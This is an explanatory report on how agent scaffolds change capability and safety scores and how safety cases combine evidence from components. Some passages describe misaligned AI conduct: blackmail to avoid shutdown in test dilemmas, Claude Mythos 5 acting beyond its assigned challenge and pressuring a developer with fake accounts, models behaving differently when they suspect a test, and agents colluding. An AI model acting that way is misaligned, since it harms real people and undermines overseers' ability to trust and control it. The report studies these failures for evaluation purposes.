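HAL's best-known cost comparison is less informative because the two web agents differ in both model and scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues report that testing Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and testing SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171, with only two points between them in accuracy.

Each harness Vats and Golev tested also had a typical way of failing, which was the same for both models. Agents in Goose mostly failed through poor reasoning. In OpenHands they tended to fail while checking their work or to run out of turns, and in OpenCode they often idled until time ran out. A developer waiting for an answer would notice the idling even if the success rates were identical.

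### One standard scaffold or several

Zhu and colleagues want researchers to compare models in a single standard scaffold, so that differences between scaffolds don't affect the comparison. The standard would fix how the prompt is laid out, how memory works and how software reads tool requests. Each benchmark would keep its own tasks and tools. Zhu and colleagues suggest starting with smolagents, an open-source library. Each revision would have a version number, and researchers would compare scores only within the same version.

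They reply to several objections. Companies could keep improving their own products, because the standard would apply only when someone compares models. Claude Code or Codex could not serve as the standard, since each suits its maker's models. A fixed test environment is less realistic than the open web, but they compare it to a written exam and argue that a candidate who fails is unlikely to succeed in practice.

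SWE-Lego's results count against that last argument. It solved about half of the repairs in OpenHands but failed more than 90 percent of them in OpenCode, largely because of a formatting mismatch.

A standard scaffold also leaves V_MS at its full size, because s equals 1, so the ranking still depends partly on which models suit that scaffold. HAL's generalist scaffold, which is built on smolagents, provides some evidence of this. When Gundlach and colleagues compared it on GAIA with a scaffold written for research questions, any two models had only about a 58 percent chance of ranking in the same order under both. Developers would also have a reason to train their models for the standard scaffold, which could make scores on it a worse guide to performance elsewhere.

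Hardy and colleagues recommend testing the same models in several scaffolds and reporting how far the conclusions change. With unlimited tasks, the number of scaffolds needed for a reliability of R is at least

s = R/(1 − R) × V_MS/V_M

In the earlier example, V_MS is half of V_M, so a reliability of 0.9 takes 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 scaffolds, which rounds up to five. Reaching 0.75 takes only one scaffold on CORE-Bench Hard but would take about 17 on Online Mind2Web. Each Online Mind2Web evaluation costs more than $450 on average, so 17 would cost over $7,600 per model. The uncertainty interval for that estimate of 17 runs from three scaffolds to more than 700, so it would make sense to run three or four and then estimate again.

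Testers could cover some of the cost by running fewer tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that, for ranking models on general ability, spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine HAL benchmarks instead of concentrating them in one raises reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. A balanced selection costs $19,000 and is about as reliable as the full set of tests, which costs over $47,000.

Gundlach and colleagues would use the product's own scaffold to predict how the product will perform, and the best of several scaffolds to find the most a model can do. However, taking the best of several noisy scores overstates ability. If three scaffolds are equally good and chance typically moves each score by 5 points, the highest of the three will be about 4 points too high on average. Testers can avoid this by choosing the best scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

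Many published scores don't name the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on a coding benchmark in a standardised scaffold and 55.4 percent in Claude Code, a larger gap than the 2 to 4 points that papers often present as real progress between models. A research group that can test only one scaffold can still name it, state its version and budget, and run the test twice. If the two runs differ by 3 points, readers will know that a 3-point lead over another model is weak evidence that one model is better.

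## Whether safety results carry over between scaffolds

A shop may read in a system card that a model seldom flatters users, shows little bias and refuses harmful requests, and want to claim the same for the agent it has built on that model. The example of the two hospitals showed that testing the model alone cannot guarantee that the agent will behave the same way, but it did not show how much safety scores change in practice.

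### Six models in three scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same safety questions to six models, first directly and then through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 scored answers. The models were the versions on sale in February 2026. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards. Under the plan, a scaffold would count as equivalent to direct use if it moved the average score by less than two points.

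The questions came from four benchmarks:

- BBQ, 800 multiple-choice questions that tempt a model to rely on a social stereotype, half of them with passages that do not contain the answer;
- TruthfulQA, 817 multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions;
- XSTest and OR-Bench combined, with 125 unsafe requests that the model should refuse and 375 that only sound unsafe;
- a sycophancy test, 500 questions in which the user's own views point towards one answer and the safe choice is to resist them.

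Gringras added the sycophancy test after noticing that the items originally registered for that purpose tested factual knowledge.

The simplest scaffold was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a text search and a notepad. Another added a critic, a second run of the same model that checked the first answer for bias, flattery and errors. The first run could then revise its answer once. In the third, called *map-reduce*, the model split the question into sub-questions, separate runs ("workers") answered them, and a final run combined the answers.

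The table shows each model's score in direct use and the change in percentage points under each scaffold. Gemini has no sycophancy results, so its scores cover only three benchmarks.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
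| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | n/a |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |

ReAct and the critic each lowered the average score across all models by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, from 75.9 to 68.6 percent, which means about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

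### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Much of the map-reduce drop comes from a flaw in how the scaffold passes on the question. Suppose a passage mentions a nurse and a builder waiting for a bus, and the question asks which is bad at mathematics. The options are the nurse, the builder and "cannot be determined".

1. The model reads the whole question and splits it into parts, such as "What does the passage tell us about each person?" and "Who is bad at mathematics?"
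2. Each worker receives only its own part. The worker with the second part doesn't know that "cannot be determined" is an option, so it may name someone.
3. The final run sees the original question with its options, but also a confident answer from the worker, and may choose the option that matches.

Gringras checked this by recording what each run received. Answer options appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step but in only 8 of 423 inputs to workers. In a further test on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, the scaffold gave every worker the options. Opus answered 189 questions safely in direct use, 157 under the original map-reduce scaffold, and 186 when workers had the options. The change recovered 40 to 91 percent of the loss for four of the five models, but none of Llama 4's. Missing options therefore explain much of the drop, but not all of it.

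The same mistake is easy to make in a real product. The shop's main model might ask the fraud-checking sub-agent "Is this customer lying?" without mentioning that "not enough evidence" is an acceptable reply. But splitting up work doesn't have to cause this problem. In a small comparison on 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points in Gringras's map-reduce scaffold and only 4 in a version from the LangChain software library that shows workers the original question. Knowing only that an agent "uses map-reduce" is therefore not enough to predict its score.

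Removing the answer options can also raise a score. Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On sycophancy, Opus resisted the user's view 42 percent of the time with options and 75 percent without them, while GPT-5.2 rose only from 57 to 60 percent. Removing the options therefore changed the top-scoring model from GPT-5.2 to Opus. Gringras scored the multiple-choice replies with an answer key and the open-ended ones with a language model, so part of the gap may come from the scoring. Agents mostly work in open-ended text, so a multiple-choice score is a doubtful guide to their behavior even before considering the scaffold.

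### Small variance and large effects

Gringras attributes 15.1 percent of the variation in outcomes to the choice of benchmark and only 0.5 percent to the type of scaffold. Yet on the sycophancy questions, map-reduce moved Opus and Llama 4 in opposite directions, with a gap of 35.6 points between the two changes. These figures are compatible because the 0.5 percent reflects only each scaffold's average effect, and opposite changes cancel in an average:

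(−16.8 + 18.8) / 2 = +1.0

With the other three models included, the average is (−16.8 + 18.8 + 3.3 − 4.2 + 1.2)/5, or about +0.5. Someone who saw only that average would conclude that map-reduce has no effect on flattery. In the variance formulas, the disagreement between models is part of V_MS, not V_S.

The share of variance is also small because each answer is either safe or unsafe, so single answers vary a lot under any scaffold. With about 74 percent of answers safe, the variance of a single answer is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The variance between the four average scores (75.9, 75.1, 75.0 and 68.6 percent) is about 0.0009, a little under 0.5 percent of that. A scaffold can therefore cause one extra unsafe answer in every 14 and still explain almost none of the variance.

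Averages over different kinds of question can hide changes too. The critic scaffold cut accuracy from 84.9 to 67.9 percent on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer, though it looks harmless overall. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of model calls fixed and changed only the instructions. Telling the reviewing runs to hunt aggressively for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2 to 22 points, and the models more often answered "cannot be determined" when the passage gave the answer. Similar instructions about misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score. Likewise, a shop that tells its fraud checker to be very suspicious could catch more fraud but also turn away more honest customers.

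For refusals, the average score can rise even when a scaffold makes a model less safe. Map-reduce raised the combined XSTest and OR-Bench score by 8.4 points, mainly because some models refused fewer harmless requests. GPT-5.2, for example, refused 37 percent of them instead of 57. But Llama 4 also refused fewer unsafe requests, 83 percent instead of 94. The benchmark has three harmless requests for every unsafe one, so a scaffold that lowers the refusal rate by 10 points on both kinds raises the score by 5 points, gaining 7.5 on the harmless requests and losing 2.5 on the unsafe ones.

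### How far the experiment reaches

The experiment is strong evidence that a scaffold can change a safety score, and that the size and direction of the change depend on the model. It is weaker evidence about agents that do real work, because the benchmarks test bias, flattery, truthfulness and refusals in answers to questions. Gringras calls them proxies, and none tests whether an agent deceives its operator or makes a payment it should not. The reassuring ReAct result has a further weakness. That scaffold calls the model again only after a tool call, and the model called a tool in 3,517 of 14,441 recorded runs. In the other three quarters, ReAct was little more than a single direct call with a longer prompt.

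The scoring method also affects the results. An earlier version of the paper used keywords to spot refusals, which would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. The study also has an unusual conflict of interest, because Opus 4.6 did most of the work of building the test software and was one of the models tested. If the software suited Opus in direct use, Opus's drop under map-reduce would look too large. The main finding holds without Opus, with an average drop of 5.6 points instead of 7.3, but Gringras wants an independent team to repeat the work with software that another model has helped to build.

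For the shop, the model's average score may be roughly right if the scaffold is simple and passes the whole question to the model. The score is a poor basis for a claim about one kind of failure in one model when the scaffold divides the work.

### Training that reaches new settings

Benchmark scores might change with the format even if training gave the model a stable disposition, such as a reluctance to deceive. The best evidence that such dispositions can carry over between formats comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses a group of tests in which an agent with tools faces a fictional dilemma and can, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time, averaged over three of these tests.

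They compared several kinds of further training:

- About 10,000 examples of dilemmas much like the test, in each of which the model behaves well, reduced the rate only to 15 percent.
- Examples of the same kind in which the model also reasons about its values reduced it to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data.
- Chats in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice did as well with 3 million tokens as the largest set of test-like examples did with 85 million.

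Training on the advice chats improved the model's behaviour as an agent, even though the chats involved no tools and the model itself faced no temptation in them. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated assessment. Training on cases similar to the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in audits that differed from those cases. Two models with almost the same score could therefore carry different risks in a new scaffold. Readers of a safety report can tell such models apart only if the developer states how closely the training resembled the test.

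*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides further evidence of transfer. AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are encouraging, but auditing a conversation is still quite different from testing an agent with a payment tool.

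Other work at Anthropic gives reasons for caution. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on the documents they trained on beforehand, so knowing the last stage of training is not enough to predict how a model will behave elsewhere. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's judgement rather than a measured rate, but Lindsey works at Anthropic and was writing seven months after the success with advice chats. That success is consistent with Lindsey's view if wide transfer is possible with the right data but still uncommon.

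A small change to the prompt can weaken a trained disposition. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often in one dilemma when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model then reverts to what it learned from fiction about AI characters. Many companies give their agents their own names, so the evaluation should use the agent's actual name.

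### From refusing in chat to acting as an agent

Early comparisons, now outdated, suggested that models are less cautious as agents than in chat. In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that leading models were surprisingly willing to carry out openly malicious tasks as agents. The same year, Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models as agents on 2,000 cases, and none scored above 60 percent for safety. Such low scores alone do not show that the scaffold caused the unsafe behavior, because the same models might also have done badly on the same cases in chat.

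More recent work isolates the difference better. Gringras cites MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that safety training from human feedback failed to prevent misalignment when a model moved from chat to agentic tasks. Kutasov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Claude 4. Nearly all of its harmlessness training consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough for models used mostly for chat but was not enough for agents. As part of the remedy, they added descriptions of tools to the training chats, although the tools were of no use for the requests, and misbehaviour in the agentic tests fell substantially.

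In a security incident in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside its assigned hacking challenge, affecting real people and organisations. The UK's AISI had given it the challenge in a simulated network, with internet access and without the safeguards of Anthropic's public models. This happened in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code.

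Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). Mythos 5 often went ahead with an attack even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A test that only asked questions would have recorded the right answer in those cases. Similarly, a model running as the refund agent may correctly explain why a second refund would be improper and still request the payment.

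Fixing one agentic failure leaves others to find. After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic published case studies from simulated deployments in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person standing in for someone else.

### When the model suspects a test

All these inferences assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would in use. That assumption is weaker if the model can tell the two apart. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 percent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

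Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests on such a model and sees no misbehaviour. If suspicion does not affect the model's behaviour, the rule of 3/n puts the true rate of misbehaviour below 0.3 percent. If the model behaves well only when it suspects a test, only the 40 runs without suspicion are informative, and the limit rises to 3/40, or 7.5 percent. More runs of the same kind would lower this limit only slowly, because only 4 in every 100 would be informative.

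The 96 percent figure does not show that the model acted on its suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post (cheema, 2026), discusses a measure that comes closer to showing this. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 in its behavioural audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. A claim about deployment depends on *evaluation invariance*, the degree to which a model acts the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. Even constant suspicion would not undermine such a claim if it never changed the model's behaviour.

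Suspecting that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often argued, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, so it may have behaved worse than if it had believed they were real. The researchers still advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. This seems right, since the excuse was also available in the original incident, where the people were real.

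The same uncertainty affects comparisons between model versions. According to XenoSpectrum, newer models did better than Mythos 5 in these investigations, but AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested. The limitations Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists for its own safety argument include the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes, and forms of misalignment that appear only in certain contexts. OpenAI's method of replaying real past tasks reduces test awareness by making tests look more like ordinary work, but it covers only one scaffold and one company's tasks.

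### Which claims a model's score can support

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a particular set of evaluations. A report therefore needs to state the scaffold, which determines the input the model receives, along with the question format, the system prompt, how the testers scored the answers and how often the model suspected it was being tested.

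A developer can make some claims about the model itself. It can claim that a new model did better than the old one on a named test in a named scaffold. It can report that the model is capable of a certain kind of misbehaviour, because one clear failure is enough to show this. It can also claim that a trained disposition extends beyond the training data, if the evidence includes tests that differ from that data and tests of agents that use tools. The advice-chat experiment supports this last kind of claim for one group of dilemmas.

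Claims that agents built on this model will refuse harmful requests, keep data private or answer without flattery need tests of the configuration, because the scaffold, the agent's name and the reviewer's instructions can each change the result. The shop can still use model scores to decide which models to test.

Such a test needs enough runs to detect the change the shop cares about. Gringras calculated that 500 cases in each of two conditions give an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of about 6 points from a score of 90 percent. By the same formula, detecting a 2-point fall takes nearly 4,000 cases per condition.

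## Safety cases and evidence from components

The shop will seldom have tested its whole agent for every claim it wants to make. It is more likely to have evidence about separate parts, such as the AI company's results for the model, a proof that the payment software keeps to its limit, and a measurement of how many false claims the approver catches. A safety case is the usual way to combine this evidence, but engineers disagree about how far evidence about the parts can support a claim about the whole.

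### What a safety case contains

A safety case makes a top-level *claim*, for example that a system will cause no more than a stated amount of harm. *Evidence*, such as test results, supports the claim, and an *argument* explains why the evidence is enough. *Assumptions* are conditions the writer takes as given, such as the locked server room in the Common Criteria. A large claim usually depends on several sub-claims, each with its own evidence. Reviewers look for *defeaters*, reasons to doubt a step in the argument.

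The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a standard definition, which requires the argument to show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". The top claim therefore has to name a system, a use and a setting, much as the scope statement in an alignment profile does. Naming them matters because evidence about one prompt, task or workload may be irrelevant to another.

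*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety directly from claims that safety holds only within defined operating boundaries. An agent's behaviour depends so much on its scaffold and context that its owner can usually defend only the second kind of claim.

### Dividing a system into subsystems

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed early method for making a safety case for AI. It covers catastrophes, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, but its six steps would also work for smaller harms.

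1. *Define the macrosystem and the decision.* The macrosystem is everything the developer wants to deploy: AI models, other software and people, such as the staff who review flagged outputs. The decision names the setting, for example a chat service for 1,000 test users.
2. *Specify unacceptable outcomes.* "No catastrophe" becomes a list of concrete events, such as a model copying its own weights off the company's servers.
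3. *Justify assumptions about the setting.* If the case assumes that outsiders cannot steal the weights, for instance, auditors can try to steal them.
4. *Divide the macrosystem into subsystems.* A subsystem might be one agent together with the classifier that monitors its outputs.
5. *Assess each subsystem alone.* The developer argues that none is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
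6. *Assess the subsystems together.* The developer looks for harms that need several of them and argues that these are unlikely too.

Small risks add up even when subsystems don't interact. If n subsystems each have an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A hundred agents with a risk of 0.01 percent each therefore have a combined risk of about 1 percent. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 percent, a tenth of that, as an example of an acceptable limit for the whole system.

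They consider this formula too simple because developers react to failures. Suppose a company will shut down all its agents as soon as it catches one attempting something catastrophic. The risk is then the chance that an attempt succeeds before the company catches one, which is

P(succeeds) / (P(caught) + P(succeeds))

if attempts are independent. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and a 49 percent chance of being caught, the result is 2 percent, however many attempts the agents make. However, an agent that fails unnoticed may learn something about the controls, so Clymer and colleagues suggest giving agents some practice attempts before measuring their success rate.

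Feakins and colleagues object to how AI researchers have used safety cases. In other industries, engineers develop the case along with the system and maintain it until the system goes out of use. An aircraft is safe because of many design decisions, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers tend to write the case at the end, mostly from tests. They also argue that proposals for separate cases, such as one for pretraining, hide how the stages affect one another. They accept that a long safety case may analyse components as well as the system, so their objection counts against replacing the case for the whole system with component cases, but not against dividing up the work.

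### What published cases include

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that the model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and that it lacked at least one. Six outside reviewers examined the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised its clarity but could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails.

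The setting was also unclear because Google DeepMind limited the claim to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had hidden anything.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues then tried to build on Google DeepMind's safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). They invented a company, RobotCorp, that wants a Gemini coding agent to write software for robots working beside people. The table compares the boundaries.

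| Case or template | Inside the boundary | Setting | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro | "AI model", not defined further | Internal deployment | Unclear |
| RobotCorp, by Barrett and colleagues | The model as RobotCorp configures it, its scaffold and permissions, code monitoring, and protections in the robots | RobotCorp's product development | Three months |
| Template by Clymer and colleagues | All AI models, other software and people in the deployment | For the developer to state | A fixed "deployment window" |

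RobotCorp's safety case excludes the base model as Google supplies it, the internet and the person who makes the decision from the system boundary. The company relies on all three but doesn't vouch for them. Barrett and colleagues could not make a case for the agent until they widened the system to include how RobotCorp develops software and how its robots respond to bad code. They also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. Because RobotCorp is fictional and the evidence for its new controls does not exist, the exercise shows how to draw a boundary but doesn't show that such an agent would be safe.

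RobotCorp could make little use of Google DeepMind's case for three reasons. The case relied on Google's oversight of its own staff and systems, which customers do not get with the model. It covered only severe harm, which the reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. It also had unresolved defeaters. Barrett and colleagues want AI companies to supply component cases that state the conditions of use, the known ways the model fails and the exact configuration tested. The shop could then at least check whether it meets those conditions.

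### When two checks share a blind spot

Stated conditions help with each part, but the shop also has to combine the results. Suppose the main model and the fraud-checking sub-agent each miss 10 percent of false claims, and the shop pays only if both approve. If their mistakes are independent, 1 percent of false claims (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. If they miss the same ones, 10 percent get past both and the second check adds nothing. The fraud checker is another run of the main model, so the combined miss rate could be close to 10 percent.

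For two checks that each miss a share p, with a correlation of ρ between their mistakes,

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The correlation ρ has to be measured. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64 percent of the time, 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The average correlation was 0.56. In the refund example, that correlation would mean both components miss 0.01 + 0.56 × 0.09, or about 6 percent, compared with 1 percent if their errors were independent. The 6 percent is only a rough guide, because judging answers is different from detecting fraud.

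A second model from another company may still make similar mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) instead found that errors were more alike among models from the same developer, but it also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with small open-weight ones. A small model that misses 34 percent of false claims could therefore be a better second check than another leading model, since together the two would miss about 4.4 percent. But it would probably also reject many honest customers.

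Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested the same idea on code and documents with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the code and documents found 64 of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. Some of Song's records are incomplete, and an automatic matcher decided which errors counted as found, with nobody checking its results by hand.

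Shared mistakes can also come from the instructions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers wrote the same missile-defence program separately and often failed on the same inputs. In the 2026 version, coding agents wrote 48 programs using various models and programming languages. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. If the shop's refund policy does not define "broken", two quite different models may misread it in the same way.

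Having three versions vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. A second check can therefore be worth having even if its mistakes are far from independent, as long as the safety case does not overstate its benefit.

The shop cannot find a shared blind spot by looking for disagreements, because two models that make the same consistent mistake produce no contradiction (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026). It has to test claims that it knows to be false and count how many get past both checks.

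### A safety case for the refund agent

A short case for the shop could have this top claim:

*From 1 December to 28 February, the refund agent, with its model, scaffold and safeguards at their 1 December versions, will lose the shop no more than $3,000 a month to false claims for more than $200. The agent answers refund requests in English, and the approver handles at most 20 requests an hour.*

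The case assumes that no more than 500 such claims arrive each month, worth $300 each on average. Smaller claims never reach the approver, so they need a separate case based on the daily limit. The top claim has four sub-claims:

1. *Model.* The main model approves at most 10 percent of the false claims.
2. *Sub-agent.* The fraud checker approves at most 60 percent of the false claims that the main model has approved.
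3. *Payment limit.* The payment software never refunds more than an order's price, and it holds any refund that would take the order's total above $200 until the approver decides.
4. *Approver.* She approves at most 20 percent of the false claims that reach her.

Together these allow 500 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 6 false claims a month, a loss of $1,800. In the earlier test, the approver caught 45 of 50 invented claims when she had 20 requests an hour. At 95 percent confidence, her miss rate is at most just under 20 percent, which supports the fourth sub-claim.

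The multiplication is valid only if the parts fit together, and each pair needs its own assumption.

| Pair | Assumption that joins them |
|---|---|
| Model and sub-agent | The shop measured the sub-agent on false claims that the main model had approved |
| Model and payment limit | The model cannot change the order records or use the payment credential directly |
| Model and approver | She checks the order records as well as the model's summary |
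| Sub-agent and payment limit | The software blocks a payment if the sub-agent rejects the claim |
| Sub-agent and approver | The invented claims used to test her are as hard to detect as those that get past both checks |
| Payment limit and approver | No refund above $200 can go through without her decision |

The fourth row requires a change to the shop's scaffold, because the main model can currently ignore the sub-agent. The fifth row is easy to overlook. The approver may catch 90 percent of the invented claims if they are crude, but far fewer of the subtle ones that fool two models.

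Suppose the shop gives the approver other duties, so she has to clear the same queue at 80 requests an hour. She previously missed 30 of 50 invented claims at that rate. If the workload caused those misses, the fourth sub-claim is now false. The model, the sub-agent and the payment software perform as before, so testing them again would not detect the problem. The table shows the effect on monthly losses for three levels of overlap between the model's mistakes and the sub-agent's.

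| Share of the model's misses that the sub-agent also misses | False claims reaching the approver | Loss if she misses 20% | Loss if she misses 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 5 | $300 | $900 |
| 60% | 30 | $1,800 | $5,400 |
| 100% (same blind spot) | 50 | $3,000 | $9,000 |

With the more realistic overlap of 60 percent, an overloaded approver raises the expected loss to $5,400 a month, which makes the top claim false. If the shop had assumed independence, it would have expected to lose only $900 a month and might have concluded that her workload hardly mattered.

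### When a group of agents is the unit

The fraud checker only gives an opinion, and only to the refund agent, so a sub-claim in that agent's safety case is enough. It would need its own safety case if it could do harm alone, for example by closing customers' accounts. It would also need one if the shop used it with other agents, because the conditions in the refund agent's case might not hold for them.

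Even a sound safety case for every agent may not cover the group. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this with a small example in which one agent has ability A, another has ability B, and a forbidden result requires both. Suppose one of the shop's agents can read customer records but cannot contact anyone outside the shop, and another can send emails but cannot read the records. Neither can leak customer data alone, but together they can if the first can pass text to the second.

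Spera accepts that security engineers have known about this problem for decades. Of 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6 percent had a step that needed several abilities at once. This shows that such combinations are common in ordinary work, but not that those tasks are dangerous. Spera works for a company that has filed a provisional patent on the proposed checking method.

Approving agents one by one cannot exclude every unsafe combination without also excluding safe ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs two numbered series of agents, each of them safe when it runs alone. A pair with one agent from each series is unsafe if their numbers match and safe otherwise. Every agent belongs to some safe pair, so a list of approved agents that allows every safe pair must include all the agents, and it then allows the unsafe pairs as well. To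 allow only the safe pairs, the shop has to approve combinations.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that the order in which agents speak can greatly change a group's answer, and that early judgements spread whether or not they are right. In a pilot that Song describes, reviewers who could see earlier conclusions only confirmed them. The shop's fraud checker should therefore see the claim before it sees the main model's opinion, and the shop should test the two in the order in which they will work.

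For larger groups, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three kinds of failure:

- *Miscoordination*, in which agents with the same goal get in each other's way. Two of the shop's agents might each refund the same order because neither knows about the other.
- *Conflict*, in which agents have opposing goals. A customer's own AI agent might flood the shop with complaints until it gets a refund.
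- *Collusion*, in which agents cooperate when they should not. Pricing agents at competing shops might learn to keep prices high.

The shop can cover the first with a safety case for its own group of agents, and the second by treating the customer's agent as part of the setting. The third needs a wider boundary than any one shop can draw, because each pricing agent might look harmless in its owner's tests.

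A developer that runs thousands of agents cannot test every combination. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring how the quality of the agents' joint work changes as the group grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000. They also suggest estimating whether agents could exchange enough forbidden messages to coordinate unnoticed. That estimate would have been relevant at OpenAI, where test agents exchanged messages before the Hugging Face break-in.

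### Tests that locate a fault

When the whole agent fails a test, its developers still have to find out which part to repair. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) compares this to ordinary software testing. An integration test runs all the parts together and is closer to real use, while a unit test runs one part and shows where the problem is.

*Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (2026) applies unit tests to a commercial order-taking agent. It divides the software around the model into layers, including routing, memory, safety and the rules for passing a case to someone else. Each layer has its own tests, which run in under a second without calling a language model and so give the same result every time. To check the method, the researchers damaged seven of the layers, one at a time. The layer tests located faults that the agent's overall success rate could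 hide. The method gives no score to a layer that no test has exercised, so an untested layer cannot appear to have passed.

The shop could benefit in the same way. If its agent normally handles 90 percent of requests correctly, chance can move the result of a 200-email test up or down by about 4 percentage points, so a memory fault that affects 2 percent of requests could easily go unnoticed. A direct test that saves a note and reads it back would reveal the fault immediately.

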